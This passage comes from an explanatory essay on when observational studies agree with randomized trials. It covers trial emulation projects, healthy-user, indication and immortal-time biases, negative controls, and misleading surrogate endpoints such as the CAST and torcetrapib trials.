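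The average can be near 1 even when individual errors are large, if they go in both directions. If one observational study's hazard ratio is half the trial's and another's is double, the average is exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale that analysts use for ratios, but both studies are badly wrong. In 18 of the 106 pairs, the observational estimate was less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's. An error of that size can make a useless treatment appear to cut risk by 30%.

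Some of the errors cancel out between fields. For major cardiovascular events, the observational ratios were on average 9% lower than the trials', which made the treatments look better than they were. For respiratory outcomes they were 20% higher, though this is based on only five pairs. This cancelling doesn't make the observational estimate for a heart drug any more accurate.

An average isn't useful because confounding can bias results in either direction. Franklin and colleagues point out that patients near the end of life are more likely than others to get rescue procedures and less likely to get preventive drugs. Records often don't show who is near the end of life, so the rescue procedures look worse than they are and the preventive drugs look better.

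Correlation is more informative here, because it measures whether treatments that did well in the observational analyses also did well in the trials. It is 1 when the paired results lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Among the 106 pairs the correlation was 0.58 (0.43 to 0.69). The square of 0.58 is about a third, which is the share of the variation in the trial results that a straight-line fit to the observational results would account for.

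### Copying a trial from insurance records

Observational studies and trials are often designed to answer different questions, and target trial emulation tries to remove this source of disagreement between them. The most careful test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project to copy 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. As Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) describe in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, the team first wrote down each trial's design: who could join, what drug they got, what the comparison was, which outcome counted and over what period. They looked for the nearest equivalent of each element in the insurance records. Then they checked that there were enough patients and that the two groups could be balanced on the main risk factors, without looking at how many patients on each drug had the outcome. They ran the analysis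 only after registering a protocol.

Follow-up began when patients started a drug, which avoids the late start that distorted the results of the hormone cohorts. The team then matched patients on one drug with patients on the other who had a similar estimated chance of receiving each drug, based on more than 100 recorded characteristics.

Matching often brought the observational estimate much closer to the trial result. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87. The unadjusted records gave 0.57, a much larger apparent benefit, and matching raised it to 0.82.

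Across the project's 32 trials, the correlation between the insurance-data results and the trial results was 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91). The team then divided the trials by how closely the insurance data could copy them. The correlation was 0.93 (0.79 to 0.97) for the 16 closer copies and 0.53 (0.00 to 0.83) for the other 16.

These numbers are encouraging but need some discounting. The team chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so agreement would probably be worse for a typical trial. They defined a "close" copy only after seeing what difficulties arose. The overall correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outliers were removed. The best evidence in the project may come from two trials that were still running when the team made its estimates. For one, the database gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 and the trial later gave 0.98. For the other, the database gave 1.35 and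 the trial gave 1.28, but that trial was so small that its result was compatible with ratios from 0.6 to 2.8.

The larger collection shows a similar pattern. Wang, Tang and colleagues classed 62 of their 106 pairs as close copies, and in those the correlation between the observational and trial estimates was 0.83 (0.73 to 0.89). The estimates differed by no more than chance would explain in 87% of the close copies, compared with 68% of the rest. This confirmation is only partly independent, because 29 of the 106 pairs come from RCT-DUPLICATE. Analysts also knew the trial's result before starting in nearly every case, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Some analysts whose results disagreed with the trial may have kept adjusting their analysis, or not published it.

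### What goes wrong in a poor copy

The individual failures in RCT-DUPLICATE are more instructive than the correlations, because they have different causes and only some involve confounding.

The most familiar kind of disagreement occurred in three trials that each compared a diabetes drug with a placebo. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary practice, so for comparison the team used patients on another drug that should not affect the outcome. In all three cases, that drug came from a much older and cheaper class. People on the newer drugs probably had higher incomes, and insurance records contain little information about income. The trials had found no effect on cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The database estimates were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, all statistically significant. Doctors who had only the database might have concluded that all three drugs protected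 the heart.

The largest disagreement in the project, over the IMPACT trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, has a different explanation. The trial's main comparison gave a ratio of 0.85 in favour of the treatment, while the database gave 1.13. Patients joining the trial had to stop their existing medication on the day of randomisation, which can itself cause flare-ups for a while. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of starting the new treatment and withdrawing the old one. Patients in ordinary practice seldom stop their medication so abruptly, so the database result may be a reasonable estimate of the treatment's effect without that withdrawal.

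For trials that began in hospital, follow-up in the insurance records could start only at discharge, because those records don't show which drugs patients take on the ward. By then, some of the early benefit had already occurred and some patients had died. For drugs that take a long time to work, the records can end before the benefit appears, because patients in ordinary practice stop treatment sooner than trial participants do.

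Timing errors can reverse a result even when the patients are the same. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a Swedish study of when to start dialysis that was modeled on the IDEAL trial. Its results agreed with the trial's, with hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97. Conventional analyses prone to timing errors gave results in the opposite direction.

Closely copying a trial's design does not guarantee the same result. The team counted its database version of ONTARGET, a trial comparing blood-pressure drugs, among its closer copies. The trial found no difference (1.01, interval 0.94 to 1.09), while the database analysis showed a clear benefit for one of the drugs (0.83, 0.77 to 0.90).

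The team also tried to detect bias without using the trial's main result, by checking outcomes where they already knew roughly what a drug does. If a drug is known to have no effect on pneumonia, an apparent effect on pneumonia suggests that something is wrong. Of 35 such checks, 29 came out as expected. But the checks were little help in deciding which main results to trust, since five of the six database results that clearly differed from their trials had passed. Some of the checks only established that the team could detect a known effect in the database, which is a weak test for confounding. And no check of this kind can catch a case like IMPACT, where the trial and the database study addressed different questions.

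### The cancer registry

Cancer research gives a much less favourable result. Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, took 141 trials from American treatment guidelines, looked for matching patients in the National Cancer Database, a nationwide hospital registry, and compared survival under the same two treatments. Before adjustment, the correlation between the registry and trial results was 0.17. Adjusting for age, income, other illnesses, tumour stage and similar factors raised it to 0.26, which still accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

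By another measure, the registry did quite well. After the same adjustment, its estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval in 70% of cases. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because the median trial had only 396 patients and therefore a wide confidence interval.

The registry analyses were much larger than the trials, with a median of 6,543 patients. Ninety-two of the trials found no statistically significant difference in survival. The registry analyses found a significant difference for 57 of these 92 with the most successful method of adjustment, and for 62 with no adjustment. Some of the small trials may have missed real differences, but a large sample also turns a small bias into a statistically significant result, as would happen with a million chat logs.

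Kumar and colleagues then looked for features that predicted when the registry would agree with a trial. They tested tumour type, treatment type, the trial's location and year, how quickly the cancer kills, the age gap between treatment groups and whether survival was the trial's main outcome. None of these predicted agreement. They also tested whether one treatment took longer than the other, which can cause immortal time bias. For example, a patient who dies two weeks after surgery, before starting chemotherapy, is recorded under "surgery alone". Everyone recorded under "surgery and chemotherapy" must have survived long enough to get both, which can make chemotherapy look more effective than it is. A difference in treatment length didn't predict agreement either.

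Closeness to the trial mattered a lot in one project, while nothing Kumar and colleagues tested mattered in the other. Part of the reason is probably that they tested features of the clinical question, while their data had the same weaknesses throughout. The registry does not record which chemotherapy drug a patient got or how fit the patient was, and fitness affects both the choice of treatment and survival. They also measured survival from diagnosis, whatever the treatment. If every copy of a trial is poor in much the same ways, differences in closeness can't explain which copies succeed.

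### Ranking the predictors

The table ranks candidate features by how strong the evidence is that they are associated with disagreement between an observational estimate and a trial. It draws on the studies above and on Heyard and colleagues' reanalysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials, as Wang, Tang and colleagues summarise it. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

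| Rank | Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data can't closely copy the trial's design | Correlation of 0.53 against 0.93 in 32 trials; p = 0.004 in 106 pairs |
| 2 | The treatment takes effect late | Predictor in the reanalysis; p = 0.03 in 106 pairs |
| 3 | Records capture the outcome poorly | p = 0.07 in 106 pairs; separate support from trials |
| 4 | Treatment starts in hospital | Predictor in the reanalysis; p = 0.11 in 106 pairs |
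| 5 | The share of men differs from the trial's by more than 20 percentage points | p = 0.07, but only nine pairs had such a gap |
| 6 | Trial participants had to stop earlier medication | Predictor in the reanalysis; no association in 106 pairs |
| 7 | The comparison group is a poor substitute for placebo | Three clear failures, too few to test |
| 8 | A check on a known effect fails | True of one in six clear disagreements |
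| 9 | No registered protocol or reporting guideline | No association in 49 studies |
| 10 | Type of cancer, type of treatment, year or place of the trial | No association in 141 trials |

Only the first feature remained significant after Wang, Tang and colleagues corrected for the number of features they had tested, and even that one failed the strictest correction. It combines several of the features below it, so it is a good summary of whether two studies addressed the same question but is of little help in identifying which difference made their results disagree.

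Positions 2 to 6 could easily change. A July 2026 correction to *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* fixed some transcription errors and removed one ineligible pair. With those changes alone, starting treatment in hospital was no longer significant as a single predictor, and delayed effects became significant. The overall correlation changed only from 0.59 to 0.58.

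Poor outcome records rank third partly because some of the evidence for their effect does not involve confounding. Mc Cord, Ewald and colleagues (2021) compared randomized trials that took outcomes from routine records with randomized trials that collected them traditionally. The trials using routine records showed smaller benefits. The gap was clearer for outcomes other than death (ratio 0.71, 0.60 to 0.84) than for death (0.92, 0.74 to 1.15), although the intervals overlap. This is roughly what one would expect if recording errors caused the gap, since a death is hard to miss or misclassify.

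The comparison group probably matters more than its rank of seventh would indicate. Wang, Tang and colleagues found no association between the quality of the comparator and agreement (p = 0.62), but only three of their 106 pairs had a poor comparator. Analysts who set out to copy a trial avoid poor comparators where they can. Most observational studies don't try to copy a trial, and many simply compare people who take something with people who don't.

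Even together, these features do not predict individual failures very well. The final statistical model in the BMJ review accounted for about 10% of the variation in how far the pairs disagreed. In *Target trials are a failed methodology*, Vinay Prasad, one of the researchers who compiled the 396 reversals, puts agreement between observational studies and trials at 60–80%. He argues that this is too low, because nobody can tell which results are wrong.

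Trials don't agree perfectly with each other, so observational studies can't be expected to agree perfectly with trials. When Franklin and colleagues compared first trials with later trials on the same question, the 50% confidence intervals overlapped for 8 of 12 questions, close to the 63% that chance alone would produce. When they compared observational studies with trials, the intervals overlapped for 8 of 16 questions, where chance would produce 60%. With so few questions, the difference between those results means little. But Prasad is right that a good average record does not make any particular finding safe to act on, and the predictors found so far only partly solve that problem.

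These features would have raised some doubts about the cases in the previous section. Neither the hormone cohorts nor the beta carotene studies closely matched the design of the later trials. The vitamin E cohorts are harder to fault on timing or dose, but they compared supplement users with non-users. That is a worse comparison than the one that made three ineffective diabetes drugs look protective.

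## How does healthy-user bias make a useless treatment look effective?

People who take vitamins or other preventive treatments tend to look after themselves in other ways. They may smoke less, exercise more and wear their seat belts. Researchers who compare them with non-users will credit the treatment with some of the benefits of those habits. This healthy-user bias can be large enough to make a useless treatment appear to halve the risk of a disease.

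### A pill that does nothing

Suppose 1,000 careful people and 1,000 careless people can take a pill that has no effect, and 80% of the careful people and 20% of the careless people take it. Over the next few years, 5% of the careful people and 15% of the careless people fall ill, whether or not they take the pill.

| | Takers | Takers who fall ill | Others | Others who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
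| Careful | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Careless | 200 | 30 | 800 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The relative risk is 7% divided by 13%, or 0.54, which is about what the nurses' study found for estrogen and heart disease.

As with the keen gardeners, analysts could remove the error by comparing like with like if they knew who was careful. Usually they have only a marker of carefulness, such as whether someone went for a dental check-up last year. If the marker is right four times in five, it labels 680 takers and 320 non-takers as careful. Of these, 640 takers (94%) but only 160 non-takers (50%) really are careful, so 5.6% of the takers and 10% of the non-takers fall ill. Among people labelled careless, the rates are 10% for takers and 14.4% for non-takers. Averaging over both labels gives rates of 7.8% for takers and 12.2% for non-takers, a relative risk of 0.64.

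The adjustment removed only about a quarter of the gap. Even adjusting for a marker that was right 19 times in 20 would leave a relative risk of 0.85.

### Patients who took their placebo

In the Coronary Drug Project, men who took their placebo regularly lived longer than those who didn't, even though a placebo contains no drug that could extend their lives. The project enrolled 8,341 male heart attack survivors between 1966 and 1969 and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of five drug treatments. Clinicians inspected their pill bottles every four months.

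One of the drugs, clofibrate, alters the level of fats in the blood. Over five years, 18.2% of the men assigned to clofibrate died, compared with 19.4% of those assigned to the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. But within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their doses died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. Judging by those two numbers alone, the drug seemed to work well for men who took most of it.

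In 1980 the investigators published the same comparison for the placebo, and the gap was wider. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* presents these results alongside those of a later aspirin trial, also in heart attack survivors.

| Assigned treatment | Deaths, good adherers | Deaths, poor adherers |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo in the same trial | 15.1% | 28.2% |
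| Aspirin | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Placebo in the same trial | 5.1% | 22.0% |

Both trials assigned pills at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to take them. (An A/B test likewise assigns users to a chatbot at random, but they decide whether to leave feedback.) For this reason, trials normally compare people by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it (an intention-to-treat analysis). Joseph Bell gave this reason in 1941, in his report on a whooping cough vaccine. However, this analysis understates what a drug does for people who take all of it.

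The pattern isn't confined to heart patients. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) pooled 21 studies with 46,847 participants. In the eight placebo groups, one of them from the Coronary Drug Project, good adherers had 0.56 times the odds of dying that poor adherers had (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.74). The odds ratio for drugs known to be beneficial was 0.55 (0.49 to 0.62). The drugs may still have been much better than a placebo, because these figures come partly from different diseases. But a low death rate among people who take a drug regularly is poor evidence that the drug works.

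Among patients taking harmful drugs, good adherers had 2.90 times the odds of dying that poor adherers had. That estimate is based on only 53 deaths in two trials, and its confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 8.11.

It is less clear why people who take a placebo regularly live longer. They may be more careful people, but the Coronary Drug Project had already excluded men who took less than 80% of their pills during a two-month practice period, so the most careless men probably never entered the trial. Some men may also have stopped taking their pills because they were getting sicker.

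The original investigators had adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, but this had little effect on the gap in deaths. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, also adjusted for each man's health at later visits. They gave extra weight to men whose pill-taking was unusual for their state of health, such as a man who kept taking his pills as he got worse. This weighting should stop recorded health from predicting who took the pills. An earlier version of their analysis had cut the gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0). The new estimates ranged from −0.7 to 4.5.

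So adjustment may work when the data are good enough. But three of the five new confidence intervals still included the original gap of 10.9 points, and the analysts knew in advance that the right answer was presumably zero. They also had 39 measurements from the start of the trial and regular updates on most of them, detail that sources such as insurance records rarely include.

### Statins and car accidents

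Statins lower cholesterol, and placebo-controlled trials have shown that they prevent heart attacks, but nobody expects them to prevent car accidents. In *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents*, Dormuth, Patrick and colleagues (2009) studied 141,086 people in British Columbia who had started a statin and had no recent record of heart disease or diabetes. They classed the 114,612 who had collected at least 120 days' supply in the first year as more adherent and the other 26,474 as less adherent. They followed both groups for an average of 4.9 years.

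After adjustment for age, sex, illnesses and use of health care, the more adherent patients had fewer car accidents (hazard ratio 0.75, 0.72 to 0.79), fewer accidents at work (0.77, 0.74 to 0.81) and fewer heart attacks (0.72, 0.67 to 0.78). Taking a statin regularly therefore seemed to protect against car accidents almost as well as against heart attacks.

Other explanations are possible for some of these results. The study did not adjust for employment, for instance, and retired people don't have accidents at work. But all seven types of accident in the study, including burns and poisoning, were less common among the more adherent patients. These patients also had 21% more tests for hidden blood in the stool, which screen for bowel cancer. Most screening is free in British Columbia, so a difference in income is unlikely to explain that.

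Dormuth and colleagues point out that the direction of healthy-user bias is predictable. It makes useless treatments look protective and useful ones look better than they are, and it can hide harm. If people who chose a preventive treatment do worse than people who didn't, the treatment may be more harmful than it appears.

### Flu vaccine before the flu season

Many observational studies have found that elderly people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die in winter. If the vaccine is responsible, the difference should appear when flu is circulating. Lisa Jackson and colleagues checked this in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), using eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. The table gives the risks for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people.

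| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

The vaccine seemed to work best before there was much flu to prevent. A plausible explanation is that people close to death don't get a flu shot in the autumn. Many of them die soon afterwards, which leaves the unvaccinated group healthier and narrows the gap in death rates between the groups. An effective vaccine should interrupt this trend by lowering the relative risk during the flu season, but the relative risk in that period was 0.56, about halfway between the figures for before and after.

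These results don't show that the vaccine is useless. Flu causes only some winter deaths, so a bias this large could easily hide a real benefit.

Adjusting for patients' recorded diagnoses made the vaccine look even more effective in all three periods, including the one before the season, when its true effect should have been close to zero. In the pill example, adjusting for a poor marker at least moved the estimate in the right direction. Adjusting for diagnoses can move it in the wrong direction, because a diagnosis partly reflects how often someone sees a doctor. If vaccinated people have more diagnoses but are less frail, the adjustment overestimates how sick they are, and therefore how much the vaccine helped them.

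*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* describes the same two problems among about 140,000 elderly people in Manitoba. The apparent benefit was largest before flu season, and adjustment increased it. People who had been vaccinated two years running and then skipped the vaccine had a much higher risk of death before the season began (odds ratio 2.45). Presumably many skipped it because they had become seriously ill.

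*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reviews other explanations for the off-season benefit. Hak and colleagues suggested that some flu circulates outside the season and that flu can cause deaths months after the illness. Nichol and colleagues objected that many frail people do get vaccinated. But neither point easily explains why the benefit would be greatest before the season. Wong and colleagues also tested the off-season benefit with an instrumental variable, which affects who gets the vaccine but has no other connection with who dies, and so works rather like a lottery. In their analysis, the benefit disappeared.

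Healthy-user bias also appeared in studies of COVID-19 vaccines. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* cites a study of nearly seven million people in which mRNA vaccine recipients had 0.38 to 0.48 times unvaccinated people's risk of dying from causes other than COVID-19.

### Biases that need a different explanation

Doctors often give a treatment to the patients who need it most, so rescue procedures can look worse than they are. This is called confounding by indication. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a third, from 30% to 20% in severe cases and from 6% to 4% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of 1,000 severe cases and 20% of 1,000 mild ones. Then 16.8% of the treated patients die, compared with 10.8% of the untreated ones, so the drug appears to increase deaths by more than half.

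In the RALES trial, the heart failure drug spironolactone reduced deaths by 30% (hazard ratio 0.70, 0.60 to 0.82). *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission* describes an attempt to reproduce that result from patient records by matching treated patients with similar untreated ones. Just over 80% of the treated patients survived the first year, about the same as in the trial. But they died considerably more often than their untreated matches, probably because doctors had prescribed the drug after seeing signs of severity that the records did not contain.

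Immortal time bias, a possible problem in the cancer registry comparisons, can occur even if the two groups are equally healthy and careful. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives the example of a study of 22,620 elderly patients in Ontario who had been in hospital with chronic lung disease. The researchers followed patients from the day they left hospital and counted them as users if they filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days, as 11,481 did. Users had a 29% lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.71, 0.65 to 0.78). But patients who died in the first few days had little chance to fill a prescription and be counted as users.

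Imagine that 1,000 patients leave hospital and that half of them plan to collect a useless inhaler on day 90. In each half, 50 die before day 90 and 50 die later. The 50 who planned to collect the inhaler but died before day 90 count as non-users. The records therefore contain 450 users, of whom 50 died (11%), and 550 non-users, of whom 150 died (27%).

This mistake has been known since the 1970s, according to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, but is still common. It probably explains why the diabetes drug metformin seemed to prevent cancer. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 (GLP-1) Receptor Agonists and Cancer Prevention* cites work by Suissa and colleagues, who found immortal time bias in many of the studies that reported this benefit. Studies that avoided such errors found no effect.

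The hormone cohorts missed early heart attacks because they mostly enrolled women who were already taking hormones. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains that such studies can also miss people who reacted badly and stopped early. Suppose 1,000 people start a useless drug, and 200 of them are frail, with a 20% risk of death, while the rest have a 5% risk. If the frail ones all quit because of side effects, the remaining users have a death rate of 5%. A group like the original 1,000 that never took the drug has a death rate of 8%, so the drug appears to cut deaths by more than a third.

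### What the remedies can't fix

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends a new-user design for the last of these problems. This design, which the insurance-records project used, follows people from the day they start a treatment. To avoid immortal time bias as well, researchers must classify people by what is known on the day follow-up begins, or count the days before the first prescription as untreated.

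Neither rule makes people who start a treatment similar to people who don't. Elderly people, for example, decide each autumn whether to have the flu vaccine, so the vaccinated group was not made up of survivors of some earlier risky period. Yet the false benefit was largest soon after vaccination.

Comparing two active drugs for the same condition removes more of this difference, because both groups have the condition, saw a doctor and accepted a prescription. But doctors may still steer certain patients towards one of the drugs, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* calls channeling bias. Income can also bias the comparison, as it probably did for the three diabetes drugs that looked protective compared with an older, cheaper class.

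Patients may also stop the two drugs at different rates. In *Initiation of eplerenone vs. spironolactone and all-cause mortality in HFrEF*, heart failure patients who started eplerenone had a 17% lower death rate than those who started spironolactone, and fewer of them stopped. They may have kept taking eplerenone because it has milder side effects, which would be a real advantage of the drug, or because they were more careful people, which would be healthy-user bias. Comparing two drugs also can't show whether either is better than nothing, since two useless pills taken by equally careful people would look equally good.

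A negative control is a comparison where the true effect is known to be zero, so any effect found reveals bias. Car accidents served as a control outcome for statins, and deaths before flu season served as one for the flu vaccine. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and the hidden factors that distort the main comparison must also distort the control comparison. Nobody can verify the second condition directly.

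Whether a study detects bias can therefore depend on which control outcome it checks. In the statin study, the hazard ratio for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.03). If Dormuth and colleagues had checked only that outcome, they would have seen no sign of bias, even though car accidents in the same patients revealed a lot of it. A control can also show no bias because the study is too small to detect it, or because two biases happen to cancel out.

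A failed negative control also doesn't measure the bias in the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that the two biases may differ in size or even direction. We therefore can't reliably correct the statin figure for heart attacks, 0.72, by dividing it by the figure for car accidents, 0.75. The result, 0.96, would mean that taking statins regularly does almost nothing for the heart, contrary to what one would expect from the trials.

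Some analysts use dozens of negative controls to estimate how far off their results typically are, then adjust their p-values and confidence intervals accordingly. This reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, and it works only if the controls are biased in the same ways as the main result. Few researchers justify that assumption. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

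## Why can a treatment improve a marker and still harm patients?

Random assignment removes healthy-user bias, but it doesn't help if a trial measures the wrong thing. Patients care about how they feel, how well they function and how long they live. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials measuring these things take a lot of resources, so researchers look for designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. One way is to use a surrogate outcome, a quicker or cheaper measure such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. This works only if treatments that improve the marker also improve the outcome it stands for.

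### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who have had a heart attack get extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who get many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, assuming this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption.

Patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomly assigned only those whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed. The marker had therefore improved on treatment in every patient in the trial. In the comparison that ended early, 755 patients took encainide or flecainide and 743 took a placebo. The table shows the deaths after an average of 10 months.

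| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely as those on placebo to die of disturbed heart rhythm, the kind of death the drugs were supposed to prevent. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010), 95% of the placebo patients and 90% of the treated patients were alive after a year, a difference of about one death for every 20 people treated. Non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching patients on these drugs would have had little warning. Nobody established how the drugs killed people. The second row suggests that disturbed rhythm wasn't the only cause, since most of those patients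 died of shock after another heart attack.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that flecainide caused more than 50,000 deaths. Any such estimate depends on how closely ordinary patients resembled those in the CAST trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the trial's results too broadly, to people with kinds of heart disease that the trial did not include.

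### Torcetrapib and pelacarsen

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk took either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL, the "bad" kind, had fallen by 25%. But patients on torcetrapib died at 1.58 times the rate of those on the statin alone (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19) and had cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate (1.09 to 1.44). The investigators stopped the trial early.

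Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which seemed a likely cause of some of the deaths. However, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because nobody had randomly assigned patients to a large or small rise, just as nobody had assigned the men in the Coronary Drug Project to take their placebo regularly. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that increased on the drug, or the blocking of CETP itself, but they didn't establish the cause.

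The most recent large failure concerns lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level depends mostly on a person's genes. In November 2026 the American Heart Association reported that the drug pelacarsen had lowered Lp(a) by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease (*Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). The drug didn't change how soon they had a heart attack, a stroke, an urgent artery procedure or a cardiovascular death. The rates of these events were 12.3% on pelacarsen and 12.1% on placebo, according to the cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026). Even patients with the highest Lp(a) didn't benefit. Unlike the drugs in the other two examples, pelacarsen appears to have been safe.

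The case for pelacarsen was better than that for suppressing extra heartbeats, because genetic studies had linked high Lp(a) with heart attacks. Parents pass on genes largely by chance, so people who inherit high Lp(a) shouldn't be less careful about their health than others. Castro suggests that having high Lp(a) from birth is very different from lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged. If so, Lp(a) may cause heart disease and still be a poor target for late treatment. She also notes that five years may have been too short and that the results don't apply to young or healthy people. Trials of other Lp(a) drugs are still running.

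The trial's investigators still advise people to have their Lp(a) measured because it helps estimate their risk. A marker can be useful for prediction even if changing it has no benefit.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

The simplest reason is that the marker and the outcome share a cause. Grey hair predicts death because both become more common with age, so dyeing it doesn't prolong life. In the hormone cohorts, confounding affected the link between the treatment and heart disease. Here it affects the link between the marker and death, which still comes from observational data even when a trial has measured the treatment's effect on the marker perfectly.

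In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets diagrammed four ways a marker can mislead, which DeMets reprints in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. Grey hair is an example of one. A disease may also harm patients through several paths, with the marker on only one of them. A drug that blocks that path will improve the marker while the disease continues along the others. The drug may also have an effect unrelated to the disease, as torcetrapib may have had through aldosterone.

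A marker can also miss a real benefit. A trial with 1,441 diabetic patients tested whether tight control of blood sugar would protect their eyesight. Early on, microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, tended to be worse under tight control. Anyone relying on that early marker would have rejected the treatment, but over longer follow-up, the patients with tight control had less visual impairment and needed less laser surgery.

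A treatment can also change how a marker relates to patients' health. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth, and in a trial of 202 postmenopausal women it increased bone density in the spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group, presumably because the new bone was denser but weaker.

A treatment can improve a marker and still harm patients even when the marker correlates perfectly with the outcome, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a graph. Suppose bone strength is exactly 10 times density in untreated women and exactly 6 times density in women on fluoride. Density predicts strength perfectly within each group, but if fluoride raises a woman's density from 1 to 1.35, her bone strength falls from 10 to 8.1.

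Sometimes patients value the marker itself. A high dose of the heart failure drug vesnarinone relieved symptoms and allowed patients to exercise more, but investigators stopped giving it after 16 patients on it had died, compared with 6 on placebo. Similarly, users may enjoy a chatbot's response that is bad for them.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. As Prentice (1989) puts it in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Let X be the treatment, S the marker and Y the outcome. Leaving out the details about timing, he turned the definition into two conditions:

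P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The first condition means that once we know a patient's marker, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. If extra heartbeats had met this condition in CAST, patients with equally few extra beats would have had the same risk of death whether they took flecainide or placebo. The second condition means that the marker is related to the outcome. Later lists, such as the one in Molenberghs (2022), *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, add that the treatment must affect both the marker and the outcome.

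The first condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Prentice considered advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. Among women without a diagnosis of advanced cancer, the risk of dying from breast cancer must be the same with and without screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The same must hold among women who do have the diagnosis, so the definition also has to be narrow enough that screening no longer affects their risk of dying from it. A definition that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other.

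Checking the condition is also difficult. Researchers need data on the true outcome under both treatments, which they use surrogates to avoid collecting. They must then show that the treatment has no remaining effect after accounting for the marker, but a study that finds no such effect may have been too small to detect one. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that Prentice's conditions are equivalent to his definition only when the outcomes have two possible values, such as dead or alive.

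A marker that predicts benefit from one treatment may not predict it from another. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole concept of surrogates, partly because lowering a risk factor may take a long time to help and may never fully make up for the earlier damage. Castro gave a similar explanation for pelacarsen 37 years later.

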